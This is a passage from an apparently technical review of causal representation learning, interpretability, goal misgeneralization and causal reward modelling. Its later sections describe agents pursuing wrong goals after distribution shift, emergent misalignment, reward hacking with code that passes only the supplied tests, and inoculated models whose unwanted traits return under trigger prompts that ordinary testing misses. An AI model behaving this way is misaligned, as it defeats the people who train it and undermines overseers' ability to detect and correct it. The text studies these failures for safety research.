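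An intervention that raises the variance of $z_1$ to 4 changes only the top-left entry, to $1/4 + \beta^2$, so the difference between the two matrices has rank one. A perfect intervention on $z_2$ removes $\beta$ from the matrix, and the difference has rank two. Invertible linear mixing preserves rank, so the learner can identify from $x$ which dataset came from an intervention on a variable without causes. Repeating the step gives the causal order. For nonlinear mixing, the same rank pattern determines $g$ up to a linear transformation, which reduces the problem to the linear case.

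Weaker assumptions give weaker results or require more data. Soft interventions reveal only which variables lie upstream of which, unless the graph is also sparse. In the theorems that Moran and Aragam review, dropping the linear Gaussian model raises the requirement to two perfect interventions per variable. Nearly all of this theory assumes unlimited data, and Moran and Aragam list how to handle finite samples and mildly wrong assumptions among the open problems.

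### One principle behind many theorems

By 2024 the field had dozens of such theorems, each with its own setting. Yao and colleagues showed that 30 of them are special cases of one result. In every setting, the method trains an encoder to preserve a property of some hidden variables that is known to stay the same across certain datasets.

| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Paired views of one scene | The values of the shared variables |
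| An intervention on one variable | The distribution of the variables that are not downstream of it |
| A time series with actions | How the unaffected variables follow from the previous step |
| Several tasks on the same inputs | The variables that the tasks have in common |
| One task in several domains | The risk of the best predictor on the relevant variables |

The theorem requires the encoder's selected outputs to satisfy the known invariance and to keep all the information about the invariant variables. Without the second requirement, an encoder that always outputs zero would qualify. The remaining variables must also change enough between the datasets that any output depending on them would break the invariance. The encoder then recovers the invariant variables as a block, meaning that its selected outputs contain all the information about those variables and none about the others,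 but may mix the invariant variables together. Isolating a single variable requires an invariance that applies only to that variable. Variables outside every invariant block generally remain unidentified.

The invariance does not have to come from a real intervention. Yao and colleagues tested this with an operation they named a "nintervention". They simulated a chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$ and replaced $z_2$ with a fresh random variable, while $z_3$ kept responding to the old one. This makes no causal sense, since the new $z_2$ affects nothing, but it leaves the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_3$ intact. An encoder trained to keep its output distribution constant recovered $z_1$ and $z_3$ well, with $R^2$ scores (the share of variance explained) of 0.863 and 0.872, but learned almost nothing about $z_2$, with a score of 0.065.

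The result makes the methods more widely usable, because an analyst needs a known symmetry in the data rather than an experiment. It also means that finding the variables does not show that the causal arrows between them are right. Learning the graph still requires causal assumptions such as interventions.

Yao and colleagues ran a practical test on videos of ants, some of which had been exposed to a chemical. The task was to label grooming behaviour from the images and then estimate the chemical's effect on it, with existing labels for only some of the videos. They trained with the variance penalty from risk extrapolation, and at a penalty weight of 100 the average bias fell to 20% of the true effect, compared with 100% for ordinary training. Much larger weights reduced accuracy. Choosing the weight still required labelled examples, so the model-selection problem from the DomainBed study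 remains, but here a small, varied set was enough.

### Concepts inside language models

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they look for concepts inside a trained language model. Their raw data are the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half used wording that could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported. For example, if a classifier can detect refusal from a layer's activations, the activations correlate with refusal, but the model may not use that information when it refuses.

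Causal abstraction offers a stricter test. Atticus Geiger and others developed it for neural networks, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for reverse-engineering them. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of what the network might be doing, then checks whether interventions have matching effects in the model and the network. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and records the activations thought to hold the sum of the first two numbers, then runs it on 1, 2, 3 with those activations swapped in. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

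Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, state the general condition:

$$\tau_{\#}\big(P^{\text{low}}_{\iota}\big) = P^{\text{high}}_{\omega(\iota)} \quad \text{for every intervention } \iota \text{ in a chosen set}$$

Here $\tau$ translates detailed states into values of the simple model's variables, $\tau_{\#}$ gives the resulting distribution, and $\omega(\iota)$ is the simple model's counterpart of $\iota$. Intervening and then translating must give the same distribution as translating and then intervening. Felekis and colleagues point out that methods for learning $\tau$ usually assume one fixed environment, so an abstraction that holds on its training data may fail when the environment shifts. They instead minimize the worst error over a set of environments close to the observed one.

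The test also depends heavily on which maps $\tau$ the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated $\tau$ can align a network perfectly with any algorithm. With nonlinear maps, interchange interventions succeeded more than 80% of the time even on untrained models with random weights. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that networks store concepts linearly.

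Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis to test, and for many behaviours nobody has one. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues try to learn the concepts from the model's behaviour instead. In their example, a language model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It says yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for middle-income jobs its answer varies with gender. The biographies therefore fall into four groups (high-income jobs, low-income jobs, middle-income men and middle-income women), and some pairs of groups differ in a single concept.

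The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the behaviour depends on the concepts through a linear function followed by the usual conversion to probabilities. This assumption alone determines the concepts up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift). The second is that, for each concept, changing only that concept would move some example from one group to another. Goyal and colleagues prove that the two assumptions together determine the concepts up to order and scale.

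Goyal and colleagues tested this on synthetic data built to satisfy the second assumption. With two concepts and a dense nonlinear mixing function, their method scored 0.90 for disentanglement, where 1 means that each learned feature captures only one concept. Two baselines without the sparsity constraint scored 0.00 and 0.02. All three representations contained full information about the concepts, but the baselines' features mixed the concepts together, as in the disc example. Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify the sparsity assumption in that case.

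### Sparse autoencoders and repeatability

A more common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$a \approx D c + b, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries in } c$$

The columns of $D$ are the features, which researchers try to interpret, the code $c$ gives their strengths, and $b$ is a constant vector. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions, in line with the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions.

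Overlap between features makes the code ambiguous. Take four features in a plane: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$, $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $d_4 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The vector $(3, 1)$ equals $3d_1 + d_2$ and also $2\sqrt{2}\,d_3 + \sqrt{2}\,d_4$. Both codes use two features, but they have no feature in common.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this can happen on a substantial scale. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has a rival that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on a non-negligible share of inputs. They also proved a positive result. Two autoencoders trained on the same distribution will nearly agree, up to the order and sign of the features, if they meet four conditions:

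- The reconstruction error is low.
- The features active on any two typical inputs are, taken together, nearly perpendicular.
- Features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.
- The strengths of the active features vary enough.

To measure agreement in practice, Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders several times with different random seeds on the 768-dimensional activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time. For each pair of runs, they matched features by similarity and computed the overlap between the active sets, which is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

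| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Allows negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also penalizes overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also uses a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two standard runs agreed on about 23 of the 40 active features for a typical input. Allowing negative strengths raised this to about 31. The multi-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least repeatable codes. On synthetic data from a random dictionary, the same design reached an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues attribute the gap to optimization difficulties, though real activations may also fit the assumed model less well.

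*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a more optimistic result, that a training algorithm recovers all the true features even when they outnumber the dimensions, assuming a particular statistical model of the activations. Real concepts are often correlated or nested, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that such concepts can be decomposed in substantively different ways. For example, Goyal and colleagues cite work in which "Einstein" breaks down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

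As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes identifiability as a stubborn problem for sparse autoencoders. It reports progress from fine-tuning the language model and its autoencoder together while pushing the features towards perpendicular directions. This makes the model easier to interpret, but the result applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original.

### What one can check in a large model

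Researchers can check some of the assumptions by computing the reconstruction error, counting how often features occur together and retraining with new seeds. Nelson and colleagues also give a formula for estimating how close the active features are to perpendicular. Their penalty improved this estimate on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, but agreement between the autoencoders' codes fell. Codes from a separate solver applied to the same dictionaries did agree more often, with the overlap rising from 0.398 to 0.472, which suggests that the dictionaries improved but the encoders could not exploit the improvement. The theorem also guarantees exact agreement only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the measured errors are around 0.15 to 0.18 on activations scaled to length 1.

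Other assumptions are much harder to test. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare with the recovered ones, and two training runs can produce the same wrong answer. Most theorems in causal representation learning require no more hidden variables than observed dimensions, whereas the sparse-autoencoder approach assumes there are more. Experimenters can change any activation, but the theorems require interventions on single concepts, and finding those concepts is the original problem. Editing prompts is an alternative if each edit changes only one concept. Joshi and colleagues note that no method can separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the available text.

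Approximate recovery may be enough. Joshi and colleagues themselves argue that tasks differ in what they need. A linear classifier works equally well on any invertible affine transformation of the concepts. Steering a model may need only the right block of related concepts, while editing a single fact needs the individual variable. The experiment by Nelson and colleagues gives some support to the idea that approximate recovery is enough. Their four autoencoders differed widely in repeatability, but classifiers built on each one's features had almost the same accuracy, between 90.6% and 90.9%. The standard autoencoder even did best at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, although Nelson and colleagues suspect that this test favours it.

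These results were obtained under the benchmark's conditions, and Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail later. They cite evidence that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features fail under distribution shift. Suppose developers train a deception detector on examples in which every deceptive answer is also evasive in style. An approximate representation may contain both concepts, and the detector could rely on either. Exact recovery would let an auditor see which concept the detector relies on, though it would not ensure that the detector relies on the right one.

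## Goal misgeneralization and the remedies tried against it

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that behaved correctly in training competently pursues the wrong goal after a distribution shift. While a classifier that relies on the wrong concept mislabels some inputs, an agent that does so may carry out a long series of well-chosen actions towards the wrong end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization formally, and a later section gives that definition.

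A robot that has learned to carry cups to the kitchen table in one house could fail in two ways in a new house. It might drop the cups or get stuck in a doorway, which would be a loss of capability, or it might carry them smoothly to the spot where the table stood in the old house, which would be goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider the second failure more dangerous because, although incompetence can cause accidents, an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

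Goal misgeneralization is different from a badly specified reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for an absence of visible dirt can learn to cover the dirt with a rug, which scores well on the reward its developers wrote. A system that misgeneralizes scores badly on its training reward, even if that reward was exactly right.

Goal misgeneralization is sometimes hard to tell apart from a misspecified reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to follow instructions, which would give informative answers even to harmful questions. If the raters had approved of such answers, the reward was misspecified. But if nearly all the training questions were harmless, "be informative" and "be informative unless that would cause harm" would have earned the same ratings, and the behaviour would count as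 goal misgeneralization. To tell which happened, we need to know how the raters scored answers to harmful questions, or would have scored them.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Throughout training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as going for the coin.

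The agent had two learned parts, a policy that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy's behaviour therefore fitted the goal "go right", while the critic's estimates fitted "be at the wall", so training on one correct reward had produced two different wrong proxies.

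In a different kind of example from Shah and colleagues, an agent moved around a simulated 3D world and earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared the world with an expert that knew the order, so following the expert worked well. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert and collected penalties along the way.

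These experiments used small networks trained from scratch and are now mostly of historical interest. They showed that the failure can happen, but gave little indication of which proxy a given network will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to prefer proxies that are easier to learn, which is plausible but hard to apply in advance. For example, they trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports training 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and finding that shape usually mattered more than colour.

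Brown and Young also found that the agents' choices between objects were largely predictable. They placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. When they trained an agent on one goal and then another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agent also learned much less about the new goal's other feature. The order of training therefore affects the final goal, and a later correction may leave the earlier goal partly in place.

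### More varied training and worst-case regret

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the proxy fails. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and it fell further with more randomization.

This works if somebody knows what to vary. The original CoinRun levels already differed in their layouts and obstacles, and the agent trained on them learned to play well but not to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggested that invariant prediction might help an agent find the true cause of its reward, but for the reason given earlier, it could not do so on those levels, where the coin is always at the end.

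It isn't safe to assume the 2% figure for other tasks either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied three maze games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In two of the games, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels separated the true goal from the proxy, while in the third, 1% was enough.

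Their explanation starts from the training objective, which in ordinary reinforcement learning is the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, a policy that always runs to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. In practice, training stops within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best average, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ it may stop at the corner policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels, and the policy loses more than $C$ on each of them, its average loss in deployment is more than $\beta C$. With one exceptional level in a thousand during training, the policy loses at most 0.001 on average in training, but it could lose nearly all of the possible return after deployment.

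Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead, meaning the return an agent loses compared with the best available policy. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, with expected return $V$, the regret is

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

An adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ to make the agent's expected regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

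$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big[G(\pi; \theta)\big]$$

If the agent always runs to the corner, the adversary keeps moving the cheese elsewhere. In the basic version of the theory, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore has expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution over the same levels, including the deployment distribution.

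The method resembles the worst-group training of an earlier section, but it compares the agent's return with the best achievable return. An adversary that looked only for low returns could pick a maze in which walls surround the cheese. Every policy fails there, so the agent would learn nothing from it. The regret on that maze is zero, so a regret-seeking adversary has no reason to choose it.

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions, that developers can train on the levels that separate the goals and that the reward is correct on those levels. Both are easy to arrange in a game, but developers of an AI system that gives medical advice would trust the reward least in the unusual cases.

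The experimental results also depended heavily on the adversary. One practical method samples levels from the ordinary training distribution and replays those with the highest estimated regret. Another, called ACCEL, also makes random edits to them. With exact regret values, ACCEL performed well in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels, down to one in 100,000. But the exact values came from an algorithm that solves each level, which developers would not have for a realistic task. The practical alternative treats the best return so far on a level as the best possible one. In a game where the agent collects keys and opens chests, this made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. The separating levels there had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return by chance, and its regret was hard to detect. When the training distribution contained no separating levels, ACCEL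 could succeed only if its edits could create them.

### Asking a mentor

Another remedy is to have the agent ask for help when it meets situations its training did not cover. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with the coin in random places and could hand individual moves over to the mentor.

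Trinh and colleagues first let the agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take, and measured that uncertainty in five ways. All five improved on playing without help. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it passed a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the new feature. Detecting unusual observations worked better, particularly when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the screen.

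However, asking the mentor for help at random moments did better than all the uncertainty measures and about as well as the best anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests came earlier, when the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

To find out how well a good rule for asking for help could perform, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which would not be possible in a real deployment. Both did far better than asking at random. The controller that received the raw screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often with a coin present (6.1% of the time) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's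 representation did not contain the coin at all. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which the critic's estimates did not change when a coin appeared.

This finding poses a difficulty for any method that searches a trained agent's internals for the right goal. If training did not require the network to represent the coin separately from the rest of the screen, it may contain no such representation. A separate system would then have to identify the coin from the pixels.

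### A proposal to recover the goal as a causal variable

In 2023, Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares (PabloAMC) posted a proposal on the Alignment Forum as an entry to a contest on goal misgeneralization. He suggested using causal representation learning to learn a model of human preferences from raw observations, and leaving the rest of the system to ordinary deep learning. The model would separate features that usually occur together. Where it could not, the agent would remain uncertain or ask people for demonstrations in situations designed so that the features occur separately. If the mechanisms behind the preferences stayed the same after a distribution shift, the learned model would still apply, and a little new data could correct any parts that had changed.

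He planned to start with grid worlds in which everything is visible except the human's preferences, and to try existing methods on the published examples of goal misgeneralization, before moving on to language.

The proposal depends on two premises. One is that the goal is a causal variable that a learner can recover. CoinRun is a simple test of this. Let $C$ be 1 when the agent touches the coin, $E$ be 1 when it reaches the end of the level, and $R$ be the reward. In training, $C$ and $E$ are always equal, so the equations

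$$R := C \qquad \text{and} \qquad R := E$$

fit the data equally well. They disagree only about what would happen if somebody moved the coin. Pictures of levels with moved coins might allow a learner to represent $C$ and $E$ separately, but without rewards they could not show which of the two matters. The proposal itself concedes that nobody can disentangle perfectly correlated features.

Causal representation learning could reduce the amount of extra information required. The closest thing to a demonstration comes from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), who used a different method in the game *CoinRun*. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards. An algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person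 looked at one image for each candidate and chose the coin. After more training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels.

The standard agent got the coin 59.1% of the time, and a policy of always moving right got it 55.5% of the time, because coins often lie in the way. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, with no human choosing between them, reached 65.4%. A single bit of human feedback therefore helped, once the algorithm had found the right pair of candidates. The company Aligned AI has kept its algorithm proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how well it would work with thousands of candidates.

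Human preferences are a much harder target than a coin. They do not appear on the screen, and PabloAMC noted that they can act as a hidden common cause of what a learner observes. The identifiability theorems in the previous section mostly need interventions on each hidden variable, or known changes in its distribution. Researchers can change a person's circumstances, but they cannot easily change one preference and be sure that the others stayed the same. People also adapt their behaviour when other parts of a system change, which conflicts with the assumption of independent mechanisms. In an earlier discussion of the idea, a commenter objected that data science cannot predict things it has no data on. PabloAMC agreed and said he meant transportability analysis, which works out when causal findings from one setting apply in another. This analysis requires knowing which mechanisms differ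 between the settings.

An agent that has a representation of the right variable will not necessarily pursue it, contrary to the other premise. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. In CoinRun, an agent with a perfect representation of the coin would still have earned full reward in training by going right.

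A developer could avoid this problem by connecting the recovered variable directly to the planner as its objective. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar when they retrained their agent on the chosen reward. But the agent then optimizes a learned estimate of what people want, and it can exploit any error in that estimate. PabloAMC acknowledged that his proposal did not explain how to point an agent at a goal, and worried that it might advance capabilities more than safety.

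Nobody seems to have carried out the plan. PabloAMC's forum page lists the proposal but no results from it, and he went on to work on quantum algorithms. The nearest published experiment with causal representations, *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun and tested them on more difficult ones, where its model detected new enemies that rival methods missed. But it kept the game's standard settings, with the coin at the end, so it tested capability and could not reveal a wrong goal. The lack of an experiment is not evidence against the idea. The grid-world version looks feasible, and a negative result there would at least have shown which premise fails first.

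### Fine-tuned language models

Clear cases of goal misgeneralization were at first hard to produce in language models. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a DeepMind test of whether a model that summarized news articles would learn the goal of stating real-world facts, and so invent some when summarizing essays that had none. The model sometimes made up facts, but overall its behaviour seemed odd rather than a competent pursuit of another goal.

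Researchers can now produce such failures deliberately. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on a mixture of two characters. "Alice" correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's level, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

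A simple model explains the result. Suppose the language model is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and expected reward $r_i$ in training. If the weights come from adjustable scores $\eta_i$ through the usual softmax function, gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mixture's average reward. Policies that do better than average gain weight and the others lose it. What a policy would do on questions outside the training set does not appear in the equation, so Alice wins, refusals and all.

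In another version, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. This requires knowing the right answer, so it is closer than refusing to competent pursuit of a different goal. Training on one label again damaged performance on the other. The result is also direct evidence against the assumption that a model will use what it represents, because the knowledge was available throughout and training changed whether the model acted on it.

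The same construction casts doubt on whether developers can rely on continued training on new data. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that treated tasks differently according to the year attached to them. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its results for that year but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. The researchers deliberately built in these conditional policies, so the experiments show that such policies can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

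Most work on remedies for language models starts from training data that contain a wanted and an unwanted trait together. These data are partly flawed, whereas the reward in CoinRun was not, but in both cases the question is which correlated feature the model will carry into new situations. A common example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad conduct, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

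Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, tries to remove the unwanted concept while the model learns. Researchers first find the directions in the model's activations that represent the concept. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, each activation vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - V V^{\top} h$$

during fine-tuning, in the forward pass and in the backward pass that computes the updates. The model cannot use the concept to fit the data, so it has to fit them some other way. Of all the remedies here, this comes closest to putting recovered concepts to work in training, and it avoids the second premise of PabloAMC's proposal. Nobody has to make the model pursue the right variable, only to keep the wrong one out of reach. But it does need the right directions. If they mix a wanted concept with an unwanted one, removing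 them will suppress both, which is the identifiability problem of the previous section in a practical form.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with several alternatives in nine set-ups and five families of models. In one set-up, the training data gave reckless advice, written in French, about extreme sports, and the aim was to teach the model French without the misalignment. On average, concept ablation kept less of the wanted trait than the best methods did for the same suppression of the unwanted one. This ranking is provisional because the uncertainty was large and Riché and colleagues were testing concept ablation against a method of their own.

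The main rival to ablation is inoculation prompting, which takes nearly the opposite approach by requesting the unwanted behaviour during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, still in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the technique against reward hacking by requesting code that passed only the supplied tests. They found that prompts work better if they strongly elicit the bad behaviour before fine-tuning.

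Inoculation prompting is limited when no prompt can produce the behaviour, for instance because the model refuses or does not yet have the skill. Riché and colleagues instead trained the unwanted trait into an adapter (a small set of extra weights), which they attached during fine-tuning and discarded afterwards. In one set-up, they trained a model on French written entirely in cipher. With the adapter, the model learned to speak ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting failed to prevent it from learning the cipher. Concept ablation did only slightly better than prompting in the three set-ups of this kind.

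Inoculation also tends to make the unwanted trait conditional instead of removing it. Riché and colleagues could bring the trait back with prompts that shared keywords with the inoculation prompt, and even with prompts that negated it. The inoculated model resembles the model with the two characters, which behaves well under one label and badly under another, and a developer who tests only ordinary prompts may not notice the trait. Compared with prompting, the basic version of the adapter produced fewer and weaker triggers but kept less of the wanted trait.

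Researchers were still working on this trade-off in September 2026. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) report that a stratified form of inoculation narrows the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour and better preserves the wanted one. The method is designed for data in which only a small subset of examples is clean. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation earlier in training and marks risky advice with a quarantine token. The model still picked up harmless properties of the marked data, such as writing in German, while the misalignment spread less. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better overall, and the paper recommends the earlier treatment as a supplement at best.

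## Causal methods for reward models

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Developers of language models usually lack a correct reward, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They instead train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Like any other predictor, a reward model can rely on spurious correlations. If it does, the language model learns to produce features that raise the score without making the answer better.

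### From pairwise choices to a score

Raters see a prompt $x$ with two answers and choose the one they prefer. The usual statistical model of their choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

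Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of one long and one short answer. They always pick the better answer, which is the longer one in 80 pairs. A reward model that has learned to detect only length gives long answers an extra score $d$. Its loss is $-80 \log \sigma(d) - 20 \log \sigma(-d)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, so $d = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. This model predicts 80% of the raters' choices, but it scores a padded wrong answer 1.39 points above a short correct one, so reinforcement learning against it teaches a language model to pad its answers.

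More data of the same kind would leave $d$ at 1.39. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make this point about spurious correlations in general in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They also describe a harder case, in which the raters themselves favour long or flattering answers, so the labels are biased and someone has to decide which influences on the raters should not count. They acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true.

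*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes training data in which agreeing with the user usually coincided with being right, and tests in which that correlation weakened or disappeared. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model picked the better answer 47% of the time. In a similar test with a misleading concept, it picked the better answer 31% of the time, compared with 49% for a random baseline.

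### The answer as a treatment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference data as the record of an experiment. The answers a person sees are the treatment, and the stated preference is the outcome. A reward model has to predict what the person would have preferred if shown different answers, which is a question about an intervention. Causal inference normally requires three assumptions to answer such a question from recorded data:

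- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the person would make whenever shown those answers.
- **No hidden confounding.** Once the recorded information is taken into account, nothing else influences both the data a person contributes and what that person prefers.
- **Overlap.** Every relevant kind of answer has some chance of appearing with every kind of prompt and user. Almost no answer occurs twice word for word, so in practice this has to hold for features such as length and accuracy.

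The last two assumptions may not hold when data is collected in the ordinary way. People write their own prompts for reasons that aren't recorded, and the answers come from a few language models with fixed response patterns. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar emphasize users' aims, which affect both what they ask and how they judge the reply.

If professionals, who want bare code, write 90% of the programming questions in a dataset, and students, who want explanations, write the other 10%, a reward model that sees only the text learns that bare code wins 90% of the time. In a school, it would be wrong about nearly every programming question. Recording each user's aim would fix this, because students want explanations both in the dataset and at the school. But if no student in the dataset had asked about programming, the effects of aim and topic would be inseparable, and someone would have to collect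 ratings from students on programming questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions like this. In their experiments, naive reward models failed when the assumptions did not hold, and causally inspired ones were more robust.

PabloAMC, whose contest entry the previous section described, had already proposed learning a causal representation of human preferences in a 2022 grant application to Open Philanthropy. He would first repeat a well-known experiment in which agents learned Atari games from human feedback, this time with causal representation learning, then modify the games to test whether the learned preferences carried over. A later project would have matched what a system learned from people's behaviour with what it learned from their language. He planned to do this with Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago. Open Philanthropy accepted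 the proposal, but PabloAMC postponed the move for personal reasons.

Later reward-model papers try only to stop the score from depending on features that should not matter, without addressing the causal structure of preferences. Several build on Veitch's theory of counterfactual invariance. A prediction is counterfactually invariant if it stays the same when an irrelevant attribute of the text changes and everything not caused by that attribute stays fixed.

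### Pairs that differ in one attribute

The most direct way to teach a reward model what matters is to show it two answers that differ only in that respect. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, automate this with a method called Crome:

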